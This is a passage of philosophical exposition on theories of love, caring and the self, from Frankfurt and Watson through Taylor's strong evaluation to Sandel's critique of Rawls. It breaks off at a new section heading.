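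The lover also identifies with the beloved, taking his interests as her own, so that she is glad when he succeeds and suffers when he fails. McKeever contrasts this with someone who gives money to a homeless woman and never thinks of her again. The donor may be unselfish, but it does not matter to the donor which homeless person receives the money. Finally, love is not under a person's direct control. Josie can avoid Jason in the hope that her feelings will fade, but she cannot stop loving him by deciding to.

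A defender of the self-interested chooser will use the third feature to argue that Josie serves herself by helping Jason, since she is happier when he does well. McKeever also notices the tension between this feature and the requirement of disinterest. Frankfurt answers that love does benefit the lover, but only if she is devoted to someone else for his own sake, so she would not get the benefit by pursuing it directly. A theorist can still count Josie's gladness as part of her welfare, but would be wrong to offer it as her reason for helping.

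### Reasons that come from love

Frankfurt thinks that the people we love are valuable to us because we love them. Parents don't start to love their child after noticing that she is exceptionally valuable, and some love children in whom they can see no particular merit. Once they love her, the fact that something would help her is reason enough for them to do it. Economists usually explain a choice by the benefit it brings, but on his view love can't be explained in the same way, as an attachment people form to those who are already valuable to them.

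Frankfurt says that a mere desire does not create reasons in this way. He imagines an urge to kill his beloved son that comes from nowhere and horrifies him. Frankfurt thinks the urge gives him no reason at all to kill his son, whereas on a common view it gives him a weak reason that much stronger reasons outweigh. In his words, a desire gives a person "a problem", which is whether to accept it as his own or shut it out. An ordering that gives every desire some weight would count this urge too.

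Frankfurt applies the same thought to the desire to stay alive, which looks like the most obvious case of self-interest. The English philosopher Bernard Williams had argued that people have a reason to go on living because they have projects they want to carry out. Frankfurt replies that this is true only of the seriously depressed. Other people want projects because they are going to go on living and would rather not be bored. They love living, presumably because of natural selection, and did not reason their way into it. If that is right, even a perfectly selfish person starts from an attachment they did not choose.

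Frankfurt's deepest objection is to the idea of a person who could choose any ends at all. Suppose a woman suspended everything she cared about and then tried to decide what to care about. She would look for what is important. But a thing is important only if it makes a difference that isn't trivial, so she would have to know which differences are important, which is the question she started with. Frankfurt concludes that she could never begin. She can work out what she should care about only from what she already cares about, and some of this must be beyond her power to change at will.

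*Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, a reply to Frankfurt, rejects the conclusion and argues that people can form their cares autonomously while being free to form them differently. Frankfurt's argument does seem to prove less than he wants, since it shows only that someone must hold something fixed while choosing. They can hold different things fixed on different occasions, as Dewey said of deliberation, so none of their cares has to be permanently beyond question.

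The argument is still strong against a self that stands apart from all its ends. But it does not weaken another part of the chooser model, the idea that preferences are given before social life shapes them. An economist could take a person's loves as given, as she does tastes, and ask no more about them than Frankfurt did.

### Where the caring came from

Frankfurt says little about how people come to care about one thing and not another. In the lectures, he says that the causes of love are many and often obscure. He says the most basic cares, such as those for life, health and some contact with other people, are part of human nature from the start, and denies that they are "transient creatures of social prescription or of cultural habit." More particular loves, for certain people, groups and ways of doing things, arise from someone's "particular makeup and experience", but he does not describe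 the process. Dewey is more helpful on why one sister loves the violin and another loves boats.

Aristotle held that people are responsible for their characters because their own past choices helped to form them. Frankfurt disagrees. He says a trait becomes a person's own when he identifies with it and takes responsibility for it, whether or not he caused it. For Frankfurt, the person's present effort to manage himself is what counts, "not the story of how we came to be in the situation".

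Watson raises the obvious difficulty in the introduction to his anthology. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions its citizens to be content with the lives it has assigned them. Such people might have second-order volitions that govern their conduct, so that they act on the desires they want to act on. Yet their freedom still seems impaired, though not in the same way as the unwilling addict's.

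Frankfurt had considered a version of this in a footnote to the 1971 essay. He says that if another person deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both of them may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick different switches for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for the light going on, though neither is solely responsible. In the later lectures, he adds that a harmonious will could come about by chance or through causes outside a person's control and be no less free.

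The switches help with the question of blame, but they do not settle whether the craving is the addict's own. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates these questions in discussing Frankfurt. He points out that a desire may belong to someone because of its role in his life or its relation to his other desires, even if he did not freely adopt it. That favours Frankfurt, and so does Dewey's account of infancy. Parents shape a child's desires before she can consent. If lack of consent alone made a desire alien, nobody would have desires of their own.

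But a skilled manipulator implants both a desire and the approval of it. The citizen's contentment with being content is part of what the state manufactured, so it is poor evidence that nothing is wrong with the rest. If he found out how and why the state had done this, he would have good reason to reconsider what he loves. Frankfurt can agree up to a point, because he thinks that people often misunderstand both themselves and the things they love. But if the citizen has all the facts and loves his life as wholeheartedly as before, Frankfurt has no further objection. Most people would want to object further, and an oppressive upbringing raises the same problem in ordinary life. Watson admits that his own theory of freedom does not solve it either.

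### Why the higher desire should win

Watson's main objection is to Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires. The unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt says that this second-order volition puts the addict on the side of abstinence. But the volition is itself a desire, and Watson asks why the addict couldn't be a wanton about it too, having it without caring whether it wins. Adding it to the conflict doesn't show which desire he identifies with, and the same problem would arise for a third-order desire.

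Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He had written that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question arises. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work, it is pointless to ask whether he also wants to have that second-order desire. Watson finds this arbitrary, because if it just means that the man refuses to go any higher, it does not explain why stopping there gives the desire authority. If the commitment is what gives the desire authority, then the hierarchy of desires does not explain that authority, and a man can commit himself directly to a course of action.

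Watson replaces them with a distinction between desiring and valuing. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his opponent in the face, but neither sees anything good in doing so. Roughly, a person's values are the aims and principles that he would, in a cool and honest moment, say make for a good and defensible life. His action is unfree when his desires move him to act against these values. People also usually ask what is worth doing before they ask anything about their own desires, which seems to describe Ana's Saturday correctly.

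In Watson's account, society is one source of desires that people do not endorse. A woman may feel guilty about moving away from her family, purely because of how they raised her, while judging that she has no reason to stay. Watson classes her reluctance with hunger and anger, as something that moves her independently of her judgment. That fits the case he describes, but her judgment may owe just as much to a teacher or a novel, so we can't distinguish desiring from valuing by asking which of the two came from society.

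In his later lectures, Frankfurt answers the question of authority differently. Identifying with a desire no longer takes a special act or a higher-ranking desire. It is the normal condition, since people accept most of what they find in themselves without noticing. A desire is theirs if they are wholehearted about it, meaning that nothing in them opposes it. This ends the regress because the desire's authority comes from the person's unity rather than from the rank of another desire.

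Frankfurt's test has a drawback, though. He says that people can accept their desires "in weary resignation" as well as with approval. After twenty years, an unwilling addict might have stopped going to clinics and no longer mind his addiction much. By Frankfurt's test, the craving that used to violate him may now be his own, just because he is tired. Watson could say that the addict still judges his life to be a bad one, and would say so if asked on a good day.

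### Whether some things deserve love

The philosopher Susan Wolf objected to Frankfurt that some things do not merit love, and that people who ask what to care about want to know what is worth caring about. Her objection applies to a man who devotes his life to keeping the gravel on his drive perfectly level, even if he is wholehearted about it, has no false beliefs about gravel, and wouldn't want to be any different. It is more urgent when a man's great love is keeping foreigners out of his town.

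Frankfurt maintained his view in his reply to Wolf, which McKeever cites for the claim that being wholehearted is better than being ambivalent, other things being equal. In the Stanford lectures, Frankfurt says that nothing is inherently worthy or unworthy of love, independently of what people are like and what they care about. But he leaves some room for criticism. A love can rest on a false belief about its object, conflict with another love, or demand more than the lover realized. A person who loved death, injury or misery for its own sake would have a deformed will but would not have made a mistake.

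The man who hates foreigners may pass all of these tests. Frankfurt accepts this, and says that when people's deepest loves conflict, there may be nothing for them to do except to "separate or to slug it out." He calls this a fact of life rather than a fault in his theory.

Frankfurt is probably right that no argument would convert the man, but the man could still be wrong, since a good argument can fail to persuade. Frankfurt relies here on his regress about importance, which he stops at the fact that somebody cares. Someone else might stop it at the fact that a child is in pain, and say that this matters whether or not the neighbours love her. Frankfurt has to explain why his stopping point is better, not just say that every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere.

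### Love that needs two people

Niko Kolodny argues that love has reasons, and that they lie in the relationship rather than in the beloved's merits. *On "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2007)* quotes his thesis that "one's reason for loving a person is one's relationship to her". A mother, for example, loves her daughter because she is her daughter. She could admit that the neighbour's girl was cleverer and kinder without having any reason to love that girl instead.

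This accounts for both why people love some individuals and not others and why love survives when the original reasons for it change, which are hard to explain together. Wong, in *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love*, calls these selectivity and constancy. If Josie loved Jason for his jokes, her love should end when he becomes dull, but ten years together can give her a reason to love him that remains.

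Frankfurt does not mention Kolodny in his lectures, but they contain a reply, which is that people often mistake what caused them to love for a reason to love. Ten years of breakfasts may have produced Josie's attachment without justifying it. But this does not explain everything people say about such cases. When a father feels nothing for a daughter he has brought up, others think he is failing to respond to something, and they do not think this of a stranger who feels nothing for her. On Frankfurt's view, the father merely lacks a love that most fathers have.

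Kolodny's account has its own problem, which the 2007 essay calls "bootstrapping". If two people's relationship consists partly in their loving each other, then citing the relationship as the reason for the love seems to make love its own justification. The essay argues that this is a problem for his thesis as an account of what love is, but not as an account of the reasons for it. Family ties are easier to handle, because a man can be someone's brother before he loves her. Kolodny also needs to separate relationships that merit love from those that don't, such as a captive's long acquaintance with his kidnapper, so Wolf's question arises again, this time about relationships.

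Kolodny's view still makes caring social in a way that Frankfurt's does not. For Frankfurt, love requires no relationship, since the beloved may never know of it and the lover need not want anything in return. For Kolodny, the reason to love someone is a fact about the two people and what has passed between them, so a person with no ties to others would have no reason of this kind. This is close to a justificatory claim, but the reason's authority comes from a particular bond, not from a community's approval.

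The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* entry (2005) classes Frankfurt's theory as a "robust concern" view, in which love consists in caring about someone for her own sake. One objection to such views is that they make the beloved too passive. The lover finds out what is good for her and tries to provide it, even against her wishes, as though she had no part in deciding what her good is. Other philosophers say lovers fuse into a "we". In *Personal Love and Intimacy*, Bennett Helm objects that a lover who simply takes over the beloved's interests as her own no longer cares about them for the beloved's sake. But he also thinks robust concern theories leave too little room for identification, and so miss the intimacy of love.

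Helm's own theory starts from patterns of emotion. Ana is anxious before her aunt's operation, relieved afterwards, and furious with a careless nurse. Each emotion responds to her aunt as someone who matters, but the whole pattern makes her aunt matter to Ana, so neither the value nor the caring comes first. Helm then extends this to people who act together and share concerns as a group. The encyclopedia compares his theory with Bagley's account, which likens lovers to jazz musicians. The musicians work out a tune by responding to one another, and lovers likewise work out together what they value and who they are.

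Suppose two brothers restore a boat. At first, one wants to sail it and the other wants to sell it. Over three winters, they come to want it done properly, with the right timber, although no buyer would notice. Neither began with that aim, and each sustains it in the other by grumbling at shortcuts. If Helm and Bagley are right, the value belongs to the pair, and a list of what each brother wanted separately would leave it out. This is a constitutive claim about two people, and it also supplies some of the history that Frankfurt left out. It does not show that whatever people come to value together is good, since two brothers could keep up a family feud in the same way.

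## Taylor on how a shared language ranks some goods as higher

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to be rid of his craving, but Frankfurt does not say why. The addict might find it degrading or merely expensive. Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher born in 1931, considers this difference very important. A person can judge a desire expensive just by adding up what it costs, but to judge it degrading he needs an idea of better and worse ways to live and words for them, which he learns from other people.

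Taylor's *What is human agency?* (1985) starts from Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires. It is a revision of Taylor's essay "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which Watson reprinted in his anthology. Taylor agrees with Frankfurt that people, unlike other animals, evaluate their own desires, but he thinks they do so in two ways.

### Two holidays and a cowardly act

Suppose a woman is choosing between an exhilarating holiday in the north and a relaxing one in the south. She compares how much each appeals to her and books the one that appeals more. Taylor calls this weak evaluation. It can involve some calculation, as when a hungry man works out that he can have both a swim and a meal if he puts off lunch.

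A clerk who has made a costly mistake badly wants to keep quiet and let a colleague take the blame, but he owns up because keeping quiet would be cowardly. This is strong evaluation, in which a person judges desires as worthy or unworthy.

In weak evaluation, a thing counts as good just because someone wants it. The clerk wants to keep quiet, but he doesn't think that wanting to makes it good. His reason for turning an option down also differs from the woman's. She gives up the south only because she can't be in two places in the same fortnight, and with more leave she would go to both, whereas more time wouldn't help the clerk. Taylor admits that the clerk also faces a conflict, between keeping quiet and being the sort of man he wants to be, but it doesn't depend on circumstances, because resisting such temptations is part of being brave.

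A preference ordering represents the two cases in the same way, ranking north above south and owning up above keeping quiet. The difference appears only when someone asks the reason for the preference or changes the options.

The word "strong" does not refer to how strongly a person feels, and the clerk's fear may be much stronger than his wish to be brave. Laitinen makes this point in *Strong Evaluations and Personal Identity* and also questions the holiday example. He argues that exhilaration and rest are good whether or not anyone wants them, which is why either holiday makes sense, while a fortnight spent wiggling one's toes in the mud of a nearby wasteland does not. So the woman is choosing between two small values, and the clerk's case differs from hers mainly in how important the value is to him. This seems right, and it makes Taylor's distinction less sharp than he intended.

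### Words that work by contrast

The woman may be unable to say why she prefers the north, but the clerk can say more about his choice because he has words such as "cowardly" and "decent". Taylor thinks these words get their meaning from contrast. Nobody can know what courage is without knowing what cowardice is, just as nobody can have the idea of red without other colours to contrast it with. A new colour word changes the range of the old ones, and Taylor says a new word for judging worth does the same to the existing words of that kind.

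The clerk can explain the appeal of keeping quiet without mentioning courage, by saying that he would keep his job. But to explain what is brave about owning up, he has to mention the fear he must resist. Pleasures don't depend on one another in this way, since someone can enjoy eating for years before she learns to swim.

So far, this shows only that the clerk needs a set of connected words. To show that he also needs other people, Taylor has to add that people learn what counts as cowardly from how others use the word, including whom they blame and whom they excuse. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) quotes Taylor's view that strong evaluations belong to "a social understanding of great temporal depth", that is, a tradition.

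The officer of 1820 belongs to a regiment where everybody calls a man who refuses a duel a coward, so he cannot easily describe refusing as brave. Then a civilian teaches him the phrase "moral courage". With it he can distinguish facing contempt from facing bullets, and he no longer applies "coward" to quite the same men. He may now think that he accepted his last challenge out of fear. He could not have reached this thought just by weighing his desires more carefully. Perhaps he could have invented the phrase himself, but he would have had to make it from words other people had taught him.

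Taylor expects utilitarians to try to translate such language into harms and benefits. A man who can't stop overeating may feel that his appetite degrades him. A utilitarian tells him that cake raises his cholesterol and makes it hard for him to climb stairs, and that his talk of degradation is left over from a childhood fear of punishment. Taylor grants that one of these descriptions may be truer to the man's situation, but doesn't claim to settle which. But Taylor suspects that the utilitarian has strong evaluations too, because he seems to admire people who calculate clearly, not just think they have more fun.

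### A dilemma that nobody chose

Some philosophers have held that people create their values by choosing them. Jean-Paul Sartre, the French existentialist, illustrates this in *Existentialism Is a Humanism* with a pupil who came to him for advice during the war. The pupil's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and his father leaned towards collaboration. He wanted to join the Free French in England (in Taylor's retelling, the Resistance), but he was his mother's only consolation. Sartre thought no principle could settle the matter, so the pupil had to make what Taylor calls a radical choice, which rests on no reasons.

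Taylor thinks the example counts against Sartre. The young man is in agony because both his mother and his country have a claim on him. If his own choice had created these claims, he could end the dilemma at any moment by cancelling one of them. He could also give himself an agonizing dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream. Taylor accepts that the young man may have to pick one claim over the other without a deciding reason, but denies that people can choose in this way what has a claim on them.

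Taylor shows why by taking away one of the claims. A man's mother is ill, and he would like a holiday on the Riviera, but he knows he ought to stay. Taylor asks how the judgment "I owe it to her" could come from a radical choice. The man might find himself staying, or saying the words, but neither amounts to making the judgment. If he becomes more convinced as he thinks it over, he is recognizing an obligation, not creating one. If he goes by which option attracts him more, he is calling a preference a duty. And if he ignores what attracts him, it is hard to see why what he does should count as a choice.

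Even promises, which people make by choice and can't cancel at will, depend on something unchosen. A man who has promised to be in two places on the same evening has created a real dilemma for himself, but his promises bind him only because people ought to keep promises, and he didn't choose that. Sartre's theory also seems to rest on something unchosen. In it, people who face up to their freedom are more honest than people who hide from it, and Taylor points out that this is a strong evaluation.

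The argument is convincing, but it shows only that some claims on people are not of their own making. A religious believer could accept it and still say that the young man's duty to his mother comes from God, not from French society.

### Frameworks and conversation

In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor argues that people need a moral framework to know who they are. A framework is a background of strong evaluations that lets a person tell what matters more and what matters less. "Moral" here covers what makes a life full or dignified as well as what people owe one another. Laitinen reports that Taylor compares a framework to a map. A woman who leaves a convent after twenty years still knows her name, her history and her tastes, but she may have no idea what would count as a good use of her time, and Taylor would say that she needs to mend her map.

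Laitinen thinks Taylor conflates two kinds of identity. Practical identity is a person's orientation in life, and it consists entirely of strong evaluations. Self-definition is broader and includes any feature the person identifies with, such as a physical trait, a habit or a reputation. Strong evaluations still help determine which features a person identifies with. For example, a man who values courage and thinks he is brave may accept some of his aggressive impulses as his own, while another man regards the same impulses as foreign to him.

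Taylor also holds that nobody finds a framework alone. Children learn the words for what matters by talking with their parents and others, and adults go on defining themselves partly by agreeing or arguing with people who are important to them. Taylor calls these relations "webs of interlocution". The other people need not be alive or present, so the former nun may go on arguing with her prioress for years after the prioress dies.

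Taylor makes a causal claim about how people learn to think about themselves, and a constitutive claim that a self exists only in relation to conversation partners. The causal claim is easier to accept, because a castaway who had abandoned his shipmates would presumably still be ashamed years later, with nobody to talk to. Taylor can reply that the shipmates are still his partners in thought, but then the constitutive claim requires only that he once had company.

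### The argument of "Atomism"

Taylor drew political conclusions from this view of persons in *Atomism* (1979). He uses the word "atomist" for the social contract theories of the seventeenth century and for later doctrines that inherited their picture of society as in some sense made up of individuals. One target was the libertarian Robert Nozick, who held that individuals have rights whether or not they have any duty to support a society. *Does Basing Rights on Autonomy Imply Obligations of Political Allegiance?* summarizes Taylor's reply, which has roughly these steps:

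1. People have rights to choose how they live because they have a capacity for choice that deserves respect.
2. Anyone who thinks that this capacity deserves respect must also think that people ought to develop it, in themselves and in others.
3. Most people can develop it only in a certain kind of society.
4. Anyone who ought to develop something ought to help sustain what it depends on.
5. So anyone who claims these rights has an obligation to belong to a society of that kind and to sustain it.

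The third premise is a causal claim, and Dewey's account of childhood supports it. But Taylor argues that people have an obligation to their society because the capacity for choice has worth, not just because society formed them. A society that stifles this capacity therefore can't use his argument to demand support.

A libertarian could reply to the third premise by arguing that families teach children to choose, so nobody owes anything to the wider society. Taylor answers that families can do this only because they belong to a whole civilization that values it. He is probably right, though his answer leaves open how much of that civilization needs a government to keep it going.

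A libertarian would lose more by giving up the first premise. If rights rested on the ability to feel pain, which a baby has without being taught, the rest of the argument would fail. But so would much of the libertarian's own case, because the ability to feel pain is a poor basis for a right to choose one's religion or trade.

The second premise is the one to attack. Respecting a capacity may require only that one not interfere with it. A woman can respect her neighbours' right to have children without thinking that they ought to have any, or that she ought to help pay for them. Taylor can reply that it would be strange to think the capacity for choice so important and not mind if children grew up without it. It would be, but a libertarian can mind a great deal, and give money to schools, while denying that he has an enforceable duty to do so.

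Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish which country a person must belong to or which laws they must obey. Also, not all individualists deny that people have obligations to society. *Taylor and Locke on Political Society*, a bachelor's thesis, argues that Locke's theory already includes such obligations.

### A dam and a common culture

Economists recognize that some goods are collective. A dam protects everyone in a valley, and nobody can buy its protection for one house alone. But its value is still the sum of its benefits to each household. If it saves 400 households £50 a year each, it is worth £20,000 a year, and pumps that kept the cellars dry at the same cost could replace it without loss.

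In "Irreducibly Social Goods", an essay in *Philosophical Arguments* (1995), Taylor argues against welfarists, who think that every good is a good for some individual. He argues that a common culture is an exception. Rothfork, in course notes on the essay, explains that Taylor distinguishes plain events from events that have meaning. A dam holds back water whatever people think of it, but a ball crossing a line is a goal only because people share an understanding of football, and nobody could describe what is good about scoring one without mentioning the game. So a culture isn't a tool for producing satisfactions that people might have got in some other way. Taylor concludes that if such experiences are worth cultivating, people should foster the cultures that make them possible "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves."

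That conclusion is premature, because a culture can be necessary for a good without being good itself. The code of honour makes it possible to behave honourably, but also to die over an insult. Similarly, recovery from an illness is good and requires having been ill, but this doesn't make illness worth fostering for itself.

Friendship, which Taylor also discusses, is a better example. Two friends value being friends, and each knows that the other does. If each secretly thought of the other only as useful company, they might enjoy their evenings just as much, but neither would have a friend. A welfarist can still say that friendship is good only because it is good for each of them. But she can't describe what either friend has without describing what they both understand, whereas she can describe one dry cellar without mentioning any other.

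### Flanagan's surfer

In *Self Expressions* (1996), the philosopher Owen Flanagan denied that a person needs strong evaluation to have an identity, an objection that Meijer discusses. Flanagan points out that normal people scratch where it itches and plan holidays without asking what is noble, and he thinks that some people hardly engage in strong evaluation. For example, a surfer could arrange his jobs, friends and home around the waves and know exactly who he is, though it has never occurred to him that surfing is a higher pursuit than golf.

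Taylor's defenders have replied that Flanagan misreads him. Ruth Abbey points out that Taylor never said every choice involves strong evaluation. Nicholas Smith objects that Flanagan considers only moral judgments, whereas Taylor includes aesthetic and other kinds of worth. Laitinen adds that a strong evaluation need not be reflective or put into words. On this view, the surfer is a strong evaluator if he quietly despises people who surf only for the photographs.

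Flanagan points out that if any judgment of better and worse counts as strong evaluation, then a snob who is convinced of the superiority of her clothes and her class is a strong evaluator too. Meijer accepts this, but insists that it doesn't make her choice of goods arbitrary, since strong evaluation concerns what is really worth wanting. He also complains that Flanagan takes a reductive view of morality, but that describes Flanagan's position without refuting it. And the more attitudes Taylor's notion covers, the less we learn about people from the claim that they are all strong evaluators.

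Taylor gives the notion more content by asking whether a person would mind losing a preference. Few people would mind if they stopped liking vanilla ice cream, but most would be appalled at the thought of no longer caring about victims of torture. The surfer would certainly hate to lose his love of the sea. Frankfurt could say this shows only that he cares about surfing, since caring about something includes wanting to keep wanting it. For Taylor's purposes, the surfer has to think he would be losing something worthy, and he might honestly say that he would just miss it. *Human agents as strong evaluators*, a chapter by Laitinen, defends the claim that people without a framework of strong evaluations would be in crisis. That may be true of nearly everyone, but the surfer seems content, and Taylor needs a reason to say that he lacks a full identity.

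### When the shared words are wrong

A whole community can share a mistaken vocabulary of worth. For example, people have confidently ranked families by purity of blood, using a full set of contrasting words. If individuals need their community's language to judge what is worthy, it is not obvious how any of them could discover the mistake.

Taylor thinks a community can be wrong about which goods are higher. Meijer stresses that strong evaluations, unlike a taste for vanilla, are meant to be true whatever anyone wants, and so can be false. In a 2011 essay, Taylor wrote that people make such evaluations on the understanding that they "track some reality". This allows for error but gives no way to detect it, and astrologers also claim to track reality. Meijer adds that Taylor is tentative about what this reality could be, since modern physics has no place for higher and lower goods.

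In the 1976 essay, Taylor says more about how people detect error. Middelkoop (2020) quotes the passage in *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation*. Taylor says that a man who wonders whether it is honest to smuggle a radio into the country has a definite yardstick, but has none when he questions his most basic evaluations. He must then rely on his "deepest unstructured sense of what is important" and look for better words to express it. Middelkoop thinks that Taylor argues too little for the absence of a universal yardstick, and tries to supply an argument from Heidegger's account of how people find the world meaningful before they theorize about it. Liberals, who hold that a person can re-examine any end, could accept Taylor's description if the person's deepest sense of what matters is also open to question.

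In later work, Taylor suggests comparing two positions at a time by asking whether the move from one to the other clears up a confusion, which requires no standard independent of both. When the officer learns to speak of moral courage, he can explain that duelling used to look brave to him because he noticed the danger from pistols but not his fear of his fellow officers. If somebody who moved in the opposite direction could not explain his old view as a confusion, that would be evidence that the officer's change was an improvement.

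The officer's colonel will also have an explanation, that the officer lost his nerve and described this in flattering terms. Further evidence, such as whether the officer takes other risks when nobody is watching, might help decide between the two explanations. But the two men may still disagree about what that evidence shows, much as they would about the results of Dewey's test.

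## Sandel and MacIntyre on unchosen attachments, roles and practices

Taylor thought people depend on one another for the words they use to judge their desires. Michael Sandel and Alasdair MacIntyre looked at other things people do not choose, such as the families, nations and crafts they are born among. Sandel (born 1953), an American political philosopher, argued in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) that such ties can be part of who a person is, and that Rawls's theory of justice has no room for them. MacIntyre (1929–2025), a Scottish-born philosopher, argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that people learn what is worth wanting by joining activities that have their own standards.

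Sandel and MacIntyre both disliked the label "communitarian". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Communitarianism* quote MacIntyre's statement that "I am not and never have been a communitarian", and add that Taylor and Walzer call themselves liberals. In his *Preface to the Second Edition*, Sandel (1998) says he is not always on the communitarian side of the debate. In his 1994 essay *Political Liberalism*, he explains that the word suggests rights should rest on whatever values a community happens to hold, a claim about justification that he thinks few if any of Rawls's critics make.

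### A self that stands behind its aims

In "The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self" (1984, reprinted in Farrelly's 2004 reader *Contemporary Political Theory*), Sandel explains and criticizes the doctrine that the right is prior to the good. Under this doctrine, a government may not sacrifice someone's rights for the general good, and it must justify those rights without assuming any particular view of how to live.

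Kant and Rawls both held this doctrine, so they needed a basis for rights that did not depend on what people happen to want. Kant found it in a rational will that he placed outside the world of experience. Rawls thought this too obscure and instead used the original position, where the parties choose principles without knowing what they value. Sandel argues that the original position can work only if real people are like the parties in that their values are not part of who they are.

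Sandel calls such a person the unencumbered self. In the book's *Conclusion* (1998), he describes it as always able to stand back from its aims, assess them and perhaps revise them. It possesses its aims but would be the same self without them. It therefore cannot have constitutive attachments, which are ties that partly make a person who they are.

Nell has inherited a share in a fishing boat that her family has worked for four generations. Her brother offers to buy it, and she has a job waiting in the city. On Rawls's account of rational planning, she should gather the facts, imagine each life, and discard any plan that is worse in every way than another. If several plans remain, she must ask herself which she wants more. Sandel thinks an unencumbered Nell can only compare her wants in this way. But if she only measures the strength of wants she already has, she hardly chooses her ends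 at all. Rawls hoped to protect people's freedom to choose their ends, but on Sandel's reading he leaves them weighing desires, as the self-interested chooser does.

On Sandel's account, Nell can also ask who she is. She may notice that after six years in the city she still listens to the shipping forecast and says "we" when she talks about the harbour, and realize that her attachment to the boat has been shaping how she judges everything else. This is a discovery, though not a final one. Sandel allows that people can reflect on their histories and gain some distance from them, though he calls that distance "precarious and provisional". Nell might reflect further and conclude that what she took for her own attachment was her father's ambition.

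Sandel describes Nell more accurately than he describes Rawls, who never tells her to forget her history when she asks what she wants more. She may want to keep the boat because she feels she belongs on it. But learning that she belongs there doesn't settle whether she should stay, and Sen objects that people still have to decide how much an identity should count. Still, Sandel has noticed that a ranking of her options doesn't show whether the boat is only one of the things she is comparing or also part of the point of view from which she compares them.

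### Whose talents are they?

Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Suppose a society can pay everyone £20,000 a year. Paying surgeons £90,000 instead would attract more of them and raise the lowest income to £25,000, while paying them £150,000 would raise it only to £22,000. The principle favours the £90,000 salary because it gives the worst off the most. If a surgeon complained that she deserved the larger salary, Rawls would reply that she did nothing to deserve her steady hands, or even the upbringing that made her willing to practise. He proposes that people treat the distribution of talents as a common asset.

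Sandel grants for the sake of argument that the surgeon does not deserve her talents, but he denies that they therefore belong to everybody. Her country has them by accident, just as she does. If the people who gain from her work are simply other people, Rawls is using her as a means to their ends, which is what he accuses the utilitarians of doing. Sandel concludes that the difference principle needs some earlier moral tie between the surgeon and those who share her gains.

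He distinguishes three ideas of community that might supply one. The fishermen in Nell's harbour run an ice house together. One pays his dues only because his catch would otherwise rot, so for him the community is instrumental. Another is fond of the others and wants the harbour to do well for its own sake, but he would be the same man if he moved inland. Sandel calls this idea sentimental, because it depends on what the members feel, and attributes it to Rawls. Nell's uncle cannot explain who he is without mentioning the harbour, so for him the community is constitutive. *Does Communitarianism Require Individual Independence?* (Cohen, 2000) quotes Sandel's description of such a tie as "an attachment they discover". Sandel thinks that only constitutive community would make the surgeon's gains "ours", and that Rawls has ruled it out by making the self prior to its ends.

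Rawls has a good reply in *Justice as Fairness* (2001). He says the common asset is the distribution of talents, not the talents themselves, so nobody else owns the surgeon's skill. She earns £90,000 from it only because other people train nurses, build hospitals and obey the law, and the difference principle sets the terms on which they all do this. People who keep up the same institutions owe one another fair terms whether or not they share an identity, just as two strangers who salvage a wreck together owe each other a fair division.

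Sandel could still ask why these terms should stop at the border, since trade does not. This is a difficulty for Rawls, but constitutive community makes it worse. Sandel says in the 1984 essay that the nation has proved too large to sustain the necessary sense of common identity, except at extraordinary moments such as war. If sharing depends on that sense, the poor have the weakest claim in countries where people feel least connected to them.

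### Loyalty, Monopoly and Salem

Sandel also thinks that constitutive attachments create obligations. A person may owe some people "more than justice requires or even permits". His discussion of Robert E. Lee in *Democracy's Discontent* (1996) illustrates how someone might owe more than justice permits. Lee opposed secession in 1861 but resigned from the United States Army because he could not fight against Virginia, his home. Sandel does not endorse the decision, but he says that Lee's predicament counts as a moral dilemma only if loyalty carries moral weight.

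That seems right, but Lee went on to command an army for a government founded to preserve slavery. The enslaved people of Virginia also had a claim on him, and he could not weigh it against his family's by learning more about who he was.

The political theorist Amy Gutmann raised this kind of worry in "Communitarian Critics of Liberalism" (1985). She wrote that the critics want people to live in Salem without believing in witches. The Puritans of Salem, Massachusetts, had a strong common identity, and in 1692 they hanged nineteen people for witchcraft. Gutmann also denied that we must see the self as either having no given ends or being wholly constituted by its community. A person can accept that she did not choose her family or her first language and still want rights against both. In *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*, Dagger (1999) likewise warns that Sandel threatens liberal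 principles he tacitly relies on.

Rawls answered in 1985 that his theory was "political not metaphysical". He said people can reason as parties to the original position without committing themselves to a theory of the self, just as they can play Monopoly without thinking they are landlords. He accepted that citizens may find it unthinkable to see themselves apart from their religion or deepest loyalties, but he held that their rights should not depend on these. Saul of Tarsus may have seen himself as a different person after becoming Paul the Apostle, but a just state would still have treated him as the same citizen.

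This answers the charge that Rawls thinks people have no constitutive attachments. Sandel then asked why people should set their attachments and convictions aside in politics, and cited the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted the national government to take no side on the morality of slavery and to let each territory decide whether to allow it. Lincoln replied that this made sense only if slavery was not wrong. Rawls can say that slavery violates equal liberty, so his theory is not neutral about it. But in his later work he draws the idea of free and equal citizens from the political culture of liberal democracies, and American political culture in 1858 was divided over who counted as a free and equal citizen. To condemn slavery at that time, he would have needed to say that the idea is true, not just that it is widely shared.

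Rawls also recognizes that society forms people, and Dewey could have accepted nearly all of his account of how this happens. The account is in Part III of *A Theory of Justice*, which few readers reached, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and it has three stages. First, a child whose parents plainly love her comes to love them in return and to want to follow their rules. Then, as she joins in games, school and work, she comes to trust people who do their part, and feels guilty when she fails to do hers. Finally, if her society is just, she sees that she and the people she cares about benefit from its institutions, and becomes attached to the principles behind them.

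### Chess for candy

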